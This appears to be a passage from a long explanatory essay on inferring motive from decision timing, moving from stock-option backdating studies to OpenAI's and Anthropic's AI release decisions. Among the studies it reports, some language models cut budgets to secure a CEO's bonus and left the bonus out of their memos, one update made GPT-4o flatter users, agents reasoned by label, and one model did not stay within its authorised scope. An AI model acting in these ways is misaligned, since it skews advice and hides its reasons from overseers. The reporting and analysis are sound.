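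One well-timed grant proves little. If a month has 20 trading days and the company ignores the share price when choosing a date, the grant has a 1 in 20 chance of falling on the day with the lowest price. The chance of this happening with four grants in a row is 1/20 × 1/20 × 1/20 × 1/20, or 1 in 160,000.

That number depends on the assumption that honest companies choose dates at random, which the consultants Comolli, Jovanovic and colleagues compared to a lottery draw. But a board might, for example, award options after a bad month to keep staff from leaving, and would then hit low prices more often. If an honest company had a 1 in 5 chance of picking the lowest day each time, its chance of doing so four times in a row would be 1 in 625. Such a run would still be strong evidence. If backdaters always picked the lowest day, it would raise a 10% suspicion to about 99%. But among 7,000 honest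 companies that each made four grants, about 11 would have the same run by luck.

The finance professor Erik Lie looked for the pattern across companies without accusing any one of them. In *On the timing of CEO stock option awards* (2004), he collected 5,977 awards to chief executives from 1992 to 2002 and identified 1,668 as unscheduled, meaning that they did not fall at the same time each year. He then compared each company's share price with what movements in the wider market would predict. Relative to that prediction, shares lost an average of about 3% in the 30 trading days before an unscheduled award, then gained 2% in the next ten days and almost another 2% in the 20 days after that. Around scheduled awards, the fall and the rise were each only about 1%.

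Executives could have produced this pattern without false dates by awarding themselves options just before good news. Lie's most important evidence against that explanation was that the market-driven part of the returns also dipped before the awards and recovered afterwards. An executive may know about an upcoming product announcement, but is unlikely to know what the whole stock market will do over the next two weeks. Lie concluded that companies had chosen at least some of the dates in hindsight, but warned that his method might be useless for identifying which ones.

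### What happened when the reporting rule changed

Until 2002, executives could often wait until after the end of the financial year to report a grant. From 29 August that year, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock-market regulator, required them to report it within two business days. The rule left little time to look back for a better date, but companies could still make a grant just before good news.

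Heron and Lie (2006), in *Does backdating explain the stock price pattern around executive stock option grants?*, used the change to separate the two explanations. For larger companies, average returns after adjusting for the market were:

| Date of unscheduled grant | Grants | 30 trading days before | 30 trading days after |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2000 to August 2002 | About 1,650 | −5.6% | +3.7% |
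| August 2002 to November 2004 | About 1,580 | −1.0% | +1.0% |

Under the new rule, the pattern disappeared when companies reported a grant within a day, and it was strongest for grants they reported at least four days later. Greater caution among executives after the collapse of Enron would not explain this difference. Companies that reported promptly may also have been more honest in other ways, so the comparison does not completely rule out grants timed to precede good news. But for grants reported on the third day, most of the rise came before the report, as one would expect if somebody had used those days to choose the grant date.

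In a later study, Heron and Lie (2009), in *What Fraction of Stock Option Grants to Top Executives Have Been Backdated*, estimated how common the practice was. They compared each company's share return in the 20 trading days after a grant with its return in the 20 days before. Without manipulation, the later return should be worse about half the time. If a fraction *p* of grants is manipulated, and the later return is always better for those, then the share *q* with a worse later return is half of the remainder:

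q = (1 − p) / 2, so p = 1 − 2q

Heron and Lie studied 39,888 stock option grants made at 7,774 companies between 1996 and 2005. In about 43.2% of them, the stock's return was lower after the grant than before it. Chance alone would give 50%, so they estimated that 13.6% of the grants had been backdated or otherwise manipulated. For unscheduled grants at the market price, the estimate fell from 23.0% before the two-day reporting rule of August 2002 to 10.0% after it. For grants reported within a day, which companies could hardly have backdated, the same method gave only 0.3%.

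The same figures show that the pattern is weak evidence about any single grant. Of every 1,000 grants, about 568 were followed by a better return, but on this estimate only 136 of those were manipulated. An investigator who knew only that the shares did better after a grant should put the chance that it was manipulated at about 24%.

The study also provides an estimate of how many cases nobody had found, which the famous tapes and memoirs cannot. Heron and Lie estimated that 29.2% of the companies, or about 2,270, had manipulated at least one grant. They cite a count of 257 companies that had announced internal reviews or come under federal investigation by March 2007. Even if all 257 were guilty, the reviews and investigations had reached only about one in nine of the estimated total.

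### Why the paperwork looked correct

An auditor who checked a backdated grant against the company's records would often have found a matching approval. According to the SEC's (2006) complaint, Kobi Alexander, chief executive of the software company Comverse, picked past dates when the share price was low. The general counsel, William Sorin, then created records stating that a board committee had approved the grants on those dates. PLANSPONSOR's *Former Comverse Counsel Settles on Backdating Charges* reported that Sorin later pleaded guilty to criminal charges and admitted conspiring with Alexander to backdate options.

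The SEC (2007) made similar allegations about Apple's general counsel, Nancy Heinen. It said she had caused the company to backdate 7.5 million options for its chief executive, Steve Jobs, to 19 October 2001, and had signed minutes of a fictitious special board meeting on that date. Heinen denied the allegations. She later paid $2.2 million to settle the case, and the SEC never charged Jobs, according to the ABA Journal's *Ex-Apple GC Settles SEC Case for $2.2M, Wants to Seek Social Justice*.

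An earlier Apple grant suggests how people can evade a statistical test. According to the complaint, as described in *SEC sees Apple backdating as one-woman fraud spree* (Parloff, 2007), Heinen emailed Jobs on 30 January 2001 with the share price for every day of that month. The lowest was $14.88, on 2 January. She suggested 10 January instead, at $16.56, to avoid claims of inappropriate conduct. The company eventually used 17 January, at $17.81, and Heinen collected the last signed approval on 7 February, when the price was $20.75. A search for grants dated on the month's lowest-priced day would have missed this one.

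Proving that an option was backdated does not establish the motive. Comverse executives received backdated options, but the SEC alleged that Alexander also used some options granted to fictitious employees to recruit and keep important staff. Someone who backdates options for a valued engineer deceives shareholders, but may do so partly because they believe it will help the company.

### Disaster aid and the timing of attacks

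Researchers have used similar methods to study political decisions. After a flood or hurricane, a US state's governor can ask the president to declare a major disaster, which releases federal money. The president has wide discretion over whether to do so, and a declaration in a closely fought state could win votes.

In *Political Disaster*, Reeves (2011) found that between 1981 and 2004 a highly competitive state in presidential elections could expect twice as many presidential disaster declarations as an uncompetitive one. The relationship appeared only after a 1988 law gave presidents more discretion, which makes it less likely that worse weather in competitive states explains it. He also estimated that one declaration gained a president more than one percentage point of the state's vote. In *The Political Economy of FEMA Disaster Payments*, Garrett and Sobel (2003) estimated from 1990s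 data that politics rather than need explained nearly half of all federal disaster relief.

These estimates depend on how well the researchers measured need and on how readily governors ask for help. If governors in competitive states ask more readily, a president who treated every request alike would still make more declarations there. Even by Reeves's own estimate, about half the declarations in a highly competitive state would also have happened in an uncompetitive one, and the data can't be used to identify which ones.

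In *Attack When the World Is Not Watching?*, Durante and Zhuravskaya (2018) used daily data on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict to test whether governments time unpopular actions to avoid attention. They found that Israeli attacks were more likely on the day before important, predictable events dominated the US news. Predictability matters because a military planner can schedule an attack around an election or a major sports final, but not around an earthquake. The pattern appeared only in attacks that risked civilian casualties and that Israel could postpone without serious consequences. Palestinian attacks did not follow it, which is evidence against a general link between the news calendar and the level of violence.

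This is good evidence about timing, but it doesn't establish the motive. A government may want less coverage to protect its leaders' popularity, which would be a political motive, or to protect relations with an ally, which would not be self-interested. The study also cannot show whether the government would have cancelled any of the attacks on a busier or quieter news day, or only moved them.

### Why the method does not yet suit AI releases

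All these studies needed many comparable decisions, a reasonable idea of what disinterested people would have done, and a measure of who stood to gain. Decisions to release AI models meet few of these conditions. Each model has different abilities and risks, companies revise their safety rules between releases, and a handful of people make most of the decisions.

Suppose a company that ignored its rivals would release a model within a week of a competitor's launch 20% of the time, and that rivalry raises this to 30%. A researcher would need about 110 comparable releases for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, using a one-sided test at the 5% level. This assumes the researcher knows the 20% figure, which nobody does. Outsiders also rarely learn which models companies held back, so they cannot count how often a company faced the choice.

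### Software that reads the record

When there are too few decisions to compare, a reviewer can only read the records of one decision more thoroughly. Language models greatly reduce the work this takes. An inspector general with a million documents could use a model to find every passage that bears on motive. But a model that rarely attributes bad motives to people might miss the passages that matter.

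*Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (Wu and Shi, 2026) provides some evidence of such a tendency. The study used a story about a doctor who learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for treatment that never took place. In different versions, the doctor says nothing or reports the fraud to the clinic, the authorities or a newspaper. Models rated the doctor's possible motives on a six-point scale, and Wu and Shi compared these ratings with those people gave in earlier studies. When the doctor reported the fraud, Google's Gemma 4 12B rated self-interest 0.87 to 1.24 points lower than people did. It rated the wish to harm the colleague 0.47 to 0.97 points lower across all four versions. Four recent Claude models also rated both motives lower than people did when the doctor reported the fraud, though some of the gaps were very small.

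The gap was clearer when nobody suggested a motive. In a similar story about an insurance employee, between 8.5% and 16.3% of people's answers, depending on the version, mentioned a wish to harm or embarrass colleagues, compared with 0 to 1% of Gemma's. When Wu and Shi added a sentence giving the employee a grudge, Gemma's share rose to between 55% and 93%. The model could therefore recognise malice, but seldom inferred it without an explicit reason.

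Wu and Shi also examined Gemma's internal activity using linear probes, simple statistical tools that estimate how strongly a model represents an idea. For self-interest and malice, the internal signal was about as weak as the ratings, so they found no sign that Gemma was detecting bad motives but leaving them out of its ratings. If it wasn't, telling a model to be blunt may not help much. For duty and concern for others, the ratings were higher than the internal signal. The probes may miss other ways a model represents motives, and Wu and Shi could use them only on Gemma because the Claude models' internal workings are not public.

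The study does not establish how models would judge an executive. A whistleblower is a sympathetic figure who often takes a personal risk, and the original story gave the doctor nothing obvious to gain. An executive's file may repeatedly mention a bonus, a rival and a share price. Models might then readily find self-interest, as they found malice once the story included a grudge, and might even find it too often. When the insurance employee stayed silent, self-interest appeared in all of Gemma's answers and 81% of people's.

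People's ratings don't provide a correct answer either, because the doctor is fictional and has no true motive to discover. Researchers could run a more useful test by giving models files from real cases in which other evidence has established what happened, such as the backdating prosecutions, mixed with files from similar innocent decisions. They could then measure how many of the proven cases a model identifies and how often it wrongly flags innocent decisions. They would have to use cases that were not in the model's training data.

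### Software that writes the record

Companies also use language models to write the analysis behind their decisions, so a self-interested reason can enter the record without any executive typing it. *Loyalty Capture* (So and Imas, 2026) tested this with eight models in 5,757 trials. Each model advised a fictional company on how much to spend on research, marketing or equipment. The chief executive would get a $250,000 bonus if operating income reached $9.8 million. In half the trials, the forecast was $30,000 short, and cutting the research or marketing budget could close the gap. In the other half, the company was already on track to reach the target.

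So and Imas instructed every model to be objective and to consider long-term value, but varied whether it reported to the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor. They measured what share of the research or marketing budget each model recommended cutting. When the bonus was at stake, that share rose by 8.1 percentage points for models reporting to the chief executive and 4.3 points for models reporting to the auditor. The bonus had no detectable effect on recommended cuts to equipment spending, which did not affect operating income.

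Some of the rise may be a reasonable response to a company about to miss a target, so the important figure is the 3.8-point difference between 8.1 and 4.3, which is uncertain. So and Imas report a one-sided p-value of 0.065, meaning that if the reporting line had no effect, a difference at least this large in the expected direction would arise by chance about 6.5% of the time. A two-sided test, which counts differences in either direction, gives 0.129. The 95% confidence interval runs from −1.1 to +8.6 points, so the data are compatible with no effect or with one twice as large as the estimate.

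Follow-up experiments provide some support. When So and Imas kept the reporting line the same and changed who would receive the bonus, the rise was 12.2 points if the bonus went to the model's supervisor and 4.2 if it went to another executive, but they tested only four models. In another follow-up, the difference between reporting to the chief executive and to the auditor was 7.8 points. So and Imas had excluded one model because of its unusual results, and including it reduced the difference to 4.2. Most of the 7.8 points came from models that became more reluctant to cut when they reported to the auditor, rather than from greater loyalty to the chief executive.

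In one trial, a model's reasoning trace (the text it generates before its answer) included a calculation that ending a research programme would raise income to $9,845,000 and earn the chief executive the bonus. The model added that the bonus should not be the main reason. In its memo, it recommended ending the programme, citing the lead chemist's departure and pressure on profit margins, but did not mention the bonus.

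So and Imas warn that this does not prove concealment, because a memo is shorter than a reasoning trace and has a different purpose. In other trials, the model's memo gave the bonus as a reason to cut. Even among memos for the auditor, 41% mentioned the bonus when the target was at risk. Few human executives would put that in writing, so a model's record may sometimes reveal more than a person's. A company that keeps only the final memo still loses any information that appeared only in the trace.

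Five of the eight models recommended significantly larger cuts when the chief executive's bonus was at stake, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Haiku and o4-mini did not. None of the eight was among the newest models when the study appeared, and several were small, cheap versions, so the figures may not apply to the systems companies now use. In four models, adding a sentence to the instructions that called the bonus a conflict of interest and said it must not influence the advice reduced the rise from 9.7 points to 1.9. A general request to disclose conflicts worked less reliably.

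Newer models have a related weakness. Yang (2026), in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, gave four AI agents, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, identical data under different labels. In one task, the same election figures were labelled as coming from the United States, Venezuela or an unnamed country. The agents were most likely to find manipulation when the label fitted what they already believed, and Yang saw the same tendency in medical and geopolitical tasks. This can be reasonable, because background knowledge should affect how an analyst reads weak evidence. But some agents also ran different analyses depending on the label, most clearly in the medical task, much as the employers in the hiring experiments changed which qualifications counted. A reader who saw only the finished analysis would not know what the agent had believed beforehand.

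Reviewers can test whether a motive affected AI-written advice by running the model again without it. They can't do this with a human decision, such as a president's choice to go to war before an election. If a company saved the instructions, documents and model version, it could run the model hundreds of times with and without any mention of an executive's bonus, and estimate how much the bonus changed the recommendation. The company would have to control the model or rely on a supplier that keeps old versions available. The test also would not show whether an executive had asked for ten memos and filed the one they liked, unless the company had kept the other nine.

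## What has come to light about past AI release decisions

AI companies have made too few comparable releases for the statistical methods above to work, so most of what outsiders know about the motives behind them comes from lawsuits, journalists and the companies' own statements. Nearly all of it concerns OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and reinstated him within days. In 2024 its co-founder Elon Musk sued the company, and the lawsuit exposed executives' messages and produced sworn testimony. Other companies may have made similar decisions that nobody had reason to litigate, so OpenAI's prominence here is weak evidence that it behaved worse.

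### What people gain from a release

A release decision is a decision to make an AI model available, restrict it or hold it back, including for use inside the company. Many of the people who make these decisions own shares in the company. Ortutay and O'Brien reported in *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* (2026) that by May 2026 OpenAI was worth $852 billion, and that it, Anthropic and Musk's SpaceX, which had absorbed his AI company xAI, were all preparing to sell shares to the public. A successful launch raises the share price, but a dangerous failure could prevent the planned sale, so even an executive who cares only about the money may want careful tests.

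People can also gain from a release without owning shares in the AI company. Altman told a Senate hearing in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI. But Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* reports that Musk's lawyers pointed to OpenAI's dealings with companies in which Altman had a stake, including the chip start-up Cerebras and the fusion-energy company Helion. A popular model needs more chips and electricity, so its release could enrich someone who owns part of a supplier. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by Keach Hagey of *The Wall Street Journal*, says that OpenAI's directors were surprised to learn that Altman personally owned the company's $175 million start-up fund. OpenAI said that the arrangement was temporary and that he had no financial interest in the fund.

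In the working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) notes that participants in a successful launch of AI far more capable than people might gain "disproportionate profits and glory". Much of the glory goes to whoever is first, so even someone who doesn't care about money has a reason to hurry. Bostrom also describes a less obvious interest in launching early. If such AI could cure diseases and reverse ageing, people who are old or ill would gain more from an early launch than people who are young and healthy.

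Suppose that launching a superintelligence now carries a 20% risk of killing everyone, and that five more years of safety work would cut the risk to 15%. An older executive with a 3% chance of dying each year has about a 14% chance of dying during the wait. Waiting would lower that executive's chance of living to see a successful launch from 80% to 73%. For a younger colleague with a 0.1% annual risk, it would raise the chance from 80% to 85%. Each could sincerely argue for the date that suits them. Millions of other people are old or ill, so the older executive's interest is partly a public one. Bostrom also points out that someone with a beloved grandchild may prefer to wait. The argument concerns a hypothetical superintelligence, so it has little bearing on an ordinary chatbot update.

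Nearly everyone who decides on a release has at least one of these interests, so having one is uninformative, as in the earlier example of executives who all own shares. An outsider needs evidence about particular decisions.

### The safety board that OpenAI shared with Microsoft

Former insiders allege that on three occasions Altman or Microsoft, OpenAI's most important investor, bypassed the two companies' joint deployment safety board or misreported its decisions.

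According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Altman told OpenAI's directors in the winter of 2022 that the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that the safety board had approved only one.

Around the same time, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India through Bing before the safety board had evaluated it. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety employee, testified that she did not think the model had posed a huge risk but worried about the precedent, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in *The New Yorker* in 2026 that Altman briefed OpenAI's directors for many hours without mentioning the test, and that an employee then asked one of them, Tasha McCauley, whether she knew about "the breach". Zvi Mowshowitz,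 writing as thezvi, quotes the passage in *OpenAI #16*.

The third case involves GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper version of GPT-4 that OpenAI announced in November 2023. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, said in sworn testimony that Altman had told her OpenAI's legal team had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. Futurism's *Under Oath* reports that she answered "no" when asked whether he had been telling the truth. Hagey had reported earlier that Murati checked with the company's top lawyer, who denied saying it.

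This accusation also appears in a 52-page memo that Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, sent to the independent directors before they dismissed Altman. One section was titled "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB", referring to the lawyer Jason Kwon and the deployment safety board. The memo does not independently confirm the accusation. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, from October 2025, Sutskever said that every screenshot in the section had come from Murati and that he had never spoken to Kwon about it. He did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety board, or whether Altman had wanted it to. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

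There is therefore good evidence that Microsoft skipped the check in India, and one well-placed witness testified under oath that Altman misstated the lawyers' view of a later model. It is less clear that the later model escaped review. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended that it did. According to Piedmont Exedra, Molo asked David Schizer, a nonprofit governance expert paid by Musk's side, to assume this was true. Schizer replied that, on that assumption, a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe.

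Altman disputed the testimony that he was dishonest and told the jury he believed he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". In closing arguments, OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy said that the documents and every other important witness supported him, according to Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026). That claim is hard to reconcile with the testimony of Murati, who also said that Altman had undermined her and did not always tell the truth, as Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* reported. She still backed his return in 2023 because she feared the company would fall apart, according to Particle.news' *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review*.

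This testimony doesn't establish why anyone would have bypassed the safety board. OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo at its first developer conference, and a fixed public date can make a long review unwelcome. But someone could also sincerely think that a cheaper version of an approved model needed no new approval, or could carelessly repeat a lawyer's remark. Microsoft made the decision in India, and its staff may have wanted to get ahead of Google or may have thought a small test didn't count as a release.

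Altman's critics also accuse him of misleading people when he had nothing to gain. In WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI*, Farrow said that people struggled to understand Altman's motives. He mentioned Altman's apparent claim to have been a champion ping-pong player, which Altman said was probably a joke. If the critics are right, the case for a commercial motive is weaker, because someone who says false things for no reason might well have had no reason for what he told Murati. Messages about the launch date, sent shortly before that conversation, would be much better evidence of his motive.

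### What the review of Altman's removal wrote down

The directors who dismissed Altman said only that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. As a condition of leaving the board, they demanded an independent investigation, which the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to conduct. OpenAI said in March 2024 that the firm had held dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents, and that the board had full confidence in Altman and in Greg Brockman, the company's president.

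According to Fortune (2024), the published summary concluded that the old board had acted within its "broad discretion" but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust but did not explain what had caused that loss. It also said that the dismissal "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security", the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. It criticised the old board for acting quickly, without conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. Sutskever later testified that the process had been rushed because the board was inexperienced.

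The sentence about safety covers only the directors' reasons for dismissing Altman, so it is not a finding about his own motives or whether his release decisions were sound. It is compatible with what the directors have said since. Toner testified that they acted on a pattern of behaviour involving his honesty and his resistance to oversight. A director who learns that the chief executive has misreported a safety approval can lose trust in him without thinking the model is dangerous. In May 2024 Toner also said that Altman had withheld information for years and that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch on Twitter (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, replied by pointing to the WilmerHale review.

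WilmerHale produced no written report of its review, according to Tech Brew. In an interview, *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman's 'unconstrained' relationship with the truth*, Farrow contrasted this with the firm's investigations of Enron and WorldCom, which led to hundreds of published pages. Directors received the findings in oral briefings instead. Altman told *The New Yorker* that he believed everyone who joined the board after his return had received the briefings, but a person with direct knowledge called this "an absolute, outright lie". Some directors said doubts about the review might make another one necessary.

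Outsiders cannot tell whether WilmerHale asked anyone about the safety board, or what it would have done with the answers. Readers could challenge Inspector General Michael Horowitz's report on the Clinton investigation because he listed the decisions he had examined and quoted the messages he had found. The published summary of WilmerHale's review gives readers nothing similar to check, so it should barely change their views.

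An older dispute shows that OpenAI's minutes may not settle such questions either. When the company created its for-profit arm, director Holden Karnofsky objected that the deal undervalued the nonprofit. *The New Yorker* reported that, according to notes from the time, he voted against it, but the minutes recorded an abstention after a lawyer for the board warned that a dissent might prompt further investigation. OpenAI said that several employees remembered him abstaining, and produced the disputed minutes.

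The directors who dismissed Altman had possible interests of their own. At Sutskever's deposition, Eddy raised Toner's past association with Open Philanthropy, a funder linked to Karnofsky, who is married to a co-founder of OpenAI's rival Anthropic. The month before the dismissal, Toner had published an article that criticised OpenAI and, as Sutskever recalled, praised Anthropic. Sutskever owned OpenAI equity. He said he had not worried about losing it, but on his lawyer's instructions he would not say what he thought it was worth. Altman's accusers also contributed to the gaps in the record, since Sutskever had sent his memo by disappearing email because he was afraid of leaks.

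### Brockman's journal and the trial without a finding

Musk accused Altman and Brockman of turning a charity into a business to enrich themselves. Through discovery, his lawyers obtained a private journal that Brockman kept in OpenAI's early years. Parts of it became public in January 2026, when Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers quoted them in her decision to send the case to trial. Molo questioned Brockman about the journal in front of the jury in May.

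In a 2017 diary entry, written while OpenAI's founders were arguing about the company's structure, Brockman asked himself what would take him to $1 billion. In another, he wrote that it would be "morally bankrupt" to start a for-profit company and cut Musk out, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). Yuan's *Personal diary of OpenAI's Brockman revealed to US jury in Musk lawsuit* (2026) reports that Brockman defended these reservations and testified that he had never committed to Musk to keep OpenAI a nonprofit. Eddy added that Musk himself had taken part in many discussions about a for-profit arm.

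The journal was private, so it is unusually good evidence that Brockman was thinking about personal wealth, but it is much weaker evidence that wealth decided the company's structure. Altman argued that only a for-profit company could raise enough money to build advanced AI. The founders of Anthropic and xAI also set up companies that could take investors' money, which supports his argument, although they too stood to become rich. The "morally bankrupt" entry is ambiguous. It records a moral concern, and its strength as evidence depends on whether Brockman later thought he had done what he had called wrong. Neither entry is about releasing a model.

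The trial did not resolve any of this. On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims. According to Daily Journal, Molo stressed that there was no finding on whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed the charity, while William Savitt, who led OpenAI's defence, said the jury had found that Musk was saving up his claims to use as a weapon against a competitor. But the jurors had answered only the question about timing, so they had made no finding about Musk's motives either.

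Molo said he planned to appeal. Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, reported that the judge thought an appeal would be difficult because the deadline issue was a question of fact and substantial evidence supported the jury's answer. If Musk won an appeal, another trial could examine why OpenAI changed its structure, but probably not why it released particular models when it did.

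The defence questioned Musk's sincerity throughout because he launched xAI in 2023 and sued the following year. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reported that Savitt implied Musk's safety concerns grew stronger whenever somebody else was in charge. Campbell, a witness for Musk, conceded that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's. A commercial motive would not make Musk's claims wrong, and the public would not have seen Brockman's journal without his lawsuit.

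### GPT-4o: a week of tests and an update that flattered

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. That July, *The Washington Post* reported that the company had compressed the safety tests into about a week and had invited staff to a launch party before it knew the results. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

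Eight days after the launch, OpenAI had described its existing practice, in which an internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed reports on a model's abilities and made recommendations before release. US lawmakers Warren and Trahan cited that statement in a letter to Altman. The statement and the *Post*'s report could both be true, since a hurried group can still follow that practice.

The launch date suggests that rivalry with Google mattered. In a lawsuit filed in August 2025, the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide alleged that OpenAI brought the launch forward for that reason. OpenAI denies responsibility for his death. The fixed date and planned party do not show that rivalry was decisive, because companies often set dates that they are willing to postpone. We would also need to know what OpenAI would have done if the tests had gone badly. Bostrom notes that safety tests are valuable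 only if decision-makers are willing and able to let the results change the deployment. There is some evidence that OpenAI was. In June 2024 it postponed GPT-4o's new voice feature by a month, partly to improve how the model detected and refused certain content, although by then it had already received the publicity from the launch.

OpenAI gave a fuller account of a later mistake. On 25 April 2025 it released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering, and it began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published in May, the company said the update had done well in automated tests and in a trial with a small number of users, but some expert testers had thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update because the trial users liked it, a decision it later called wrong.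 It said the likely cause was that it had begun to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened another training signal that had been limiting the flattery.

Few companies publish this much about how they overruled a warning. But OpenAI's statement does not name anyone or quote any messages, and the company wrote it after users had publicly mocked the update. The motive is also unclear, because user approval can indicate both that a product is helpful and that it will make money. In November 2025 *The New York Times* reported that people who tried the new version had also been more likely to return to ChatGPT daily. That points more clearly towards commercial interest, though a product manager could sincerely regard a returning user as a satisfied one. A reviewer could try to separate the two explanations by checking whether OpenAI had released any earlier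 update that users rated as more helpful but used less often.

### Agreements not to criticise the company

The employees who spoke to journalists about GPT-4o mostly did so anonymously, and one reason was OpenAI's exit agreements. In May 2024, the month of the launch, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Those who refused could lose equity they had already earned, and those who signed could not reveal that the agreement existed.

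Altman said he was embarrassed, had not known about the threat to employees' equity, and that the company had never carried it out. Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI the power to do so. The signature makes his denial less likely to be true but doesn't disprove it, since a chief executive may well sign papers without reading every clause. OpenAI dropped the practice and released most former employees from their promises. In July 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had contained similar clauses and said it would not enforce them.

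These agreements affect all the evidence in this section. Former employees who are silent about a release may have seen nothing wrong, or they may have signed. The agreements also have the most effect on people with a lot of equity, who are often the senior staff who attended the important meetings. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign, said he was risking equity worth about 85% of his family's wealth. In June 2024 he told *The New York Times* about Microsoft's test in India, which most of the public had never heard of. Murati and Sutskever testified under oath in a lawsuit, where a private promise not to criticise a company does not excuse a witness from answering.

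### When a company holds a model back

Companies can also be suspected of self-interest when they decide not to release a model. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early text-writing system, saying it feared misuse, and some researchers accused it of seeking publicity. OpenAI released the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The delay fits both explanations, since a cautious company would wait to see whether misuse appeared, and a company seeking publicity would no longer need the restriction after nine months.

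The accusation is plausible because warnings about AI can be good for business. On WNYC Studios' programme, Marantz argued that Altman's early talk of danger and requests for regulation worked as a sales pitch, especially to the researchers he wanted to hire. Calling a model too dangerous to sell also implies that it is powerful, which may attract investors.

In April 2026 Anthropic gave its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected partners instead of the public. thezvi described the purpose as fixing thousands of previously unknown security flaws that the model had found, before attackers could exploit them. Sceptics have suggested that Anthropic wanted publicity, or that it lacked the computing power to serve everyone and preferred its largest customers. The people who maintain the affected software can check part of Anthropic's explanation by confirming whether the flaws were real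 and serious. If they were, Anthropic had a proper reason to restrict the model. But it might have restricted even a harmless model if it lacked the computing power to run it for everyone, so confirming the flaws does not rule out a shortage as a motive.

What the company does next is more informative, because each reason predicts different behaviour:

| Decisive reason | What would probably end the restriction | Internal records to look for |
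|---|---|---|
| Danger | Safeguards that pass a test set in advance, or fixes to the software at risk | Test results from before the decision, and the threshold they exceeded |
| Too little computing power | New data centres, or a cheaper version of the model | Capacity forecasts and plans for pricing |
| Publicity | Fading attention, or a rival's launch of something similar | Announcements drafted before the tests were finished |
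| Fear of lawsuits or regulation | A settlement, a new law or a promise from officials | Legal advice, which the company can probably withhold |

A company's motive is hard to judge when it lifts a restriction on its model after a rival's launch. If the rival's model is equally capable, holding back protects the public less, so a company that cares only about safety might also lift the restriction then. The timing would be stronger evidence of self-interest if the model were still failing the company's own safety tests.

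The publicity explanation is less convincing for GPT-6.1 Astra. In September 2026 Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the model's planned October release because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Anthropic had described a model that was very good at a dangerous task, whereas OpenAI's model had a defect that is unlikely to impress customers who want software to act on their behalf. Self-interest could still have played a part, because OpenAI had published a report in August on an attack by its own AI agents on the AI company Hugging Face, and another failure could have damaged its reputation and invited regulation. A company that cared only about itself would therefore probably have made the same decision as one that cared only about the public.

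A company's internal use of a model would be better evidence of whether it withheld the model from customers for fear of harm or fear of embarrassment. A model that exceeds its authority can also do so while working for the company's own engineers, but those incidents might never become public. If the company let its staff use such a model freely while keeping it from customers, fear of embarrassment would be the more likely motive. An outsider would need the company's internal access logs and any exceptions that managers had approved to check this.

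## The reviews now being set up for AI release decisions

Outsiders have no general right to see an AI company's access logs or internal messages. The companies review their own releases under published safety frameworks. In September 2026, after several incidents with their models, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their offices. State and European laws add publishing and reporting requirements. Most of these reviews are meant to find out whether a model is dangerous or whether a company kept its promises, and very few look at why the company chose to release the model.

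### Who decides at OpenAI

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks from its models, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs. The company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. The group can recommend approving the release, running more tests or adding stronger protections, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. The policy also requires staff to document the group's reasoning. That record is useful, but leadership makes the decision, possibly for different reasons. When the current version of the policy came out in April 2025, it did not name the group's members, as *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* noted, so outsiders could not check what those members stood to gain.

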